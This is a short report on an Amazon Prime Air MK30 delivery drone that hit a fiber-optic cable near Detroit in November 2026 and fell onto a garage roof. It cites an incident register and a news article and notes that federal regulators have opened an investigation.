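Another MK30 crashed near Detroit on November 20, 2026. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, an entry in an online register of incidents, the drone had just delivered a package and was climbing away when it hit the cable and lost a propeller. It came down on the roof of a garage or shed and became tangled in power lines. Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that federal regulators have opened an investigation. Cameras and lidar often miss thin obstacles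 such as cables, but investigators have not yet said whether the drone detected this one. None of these accounts includes the number of flights Amazon made, so they cannot be used to calculate a collision rate.
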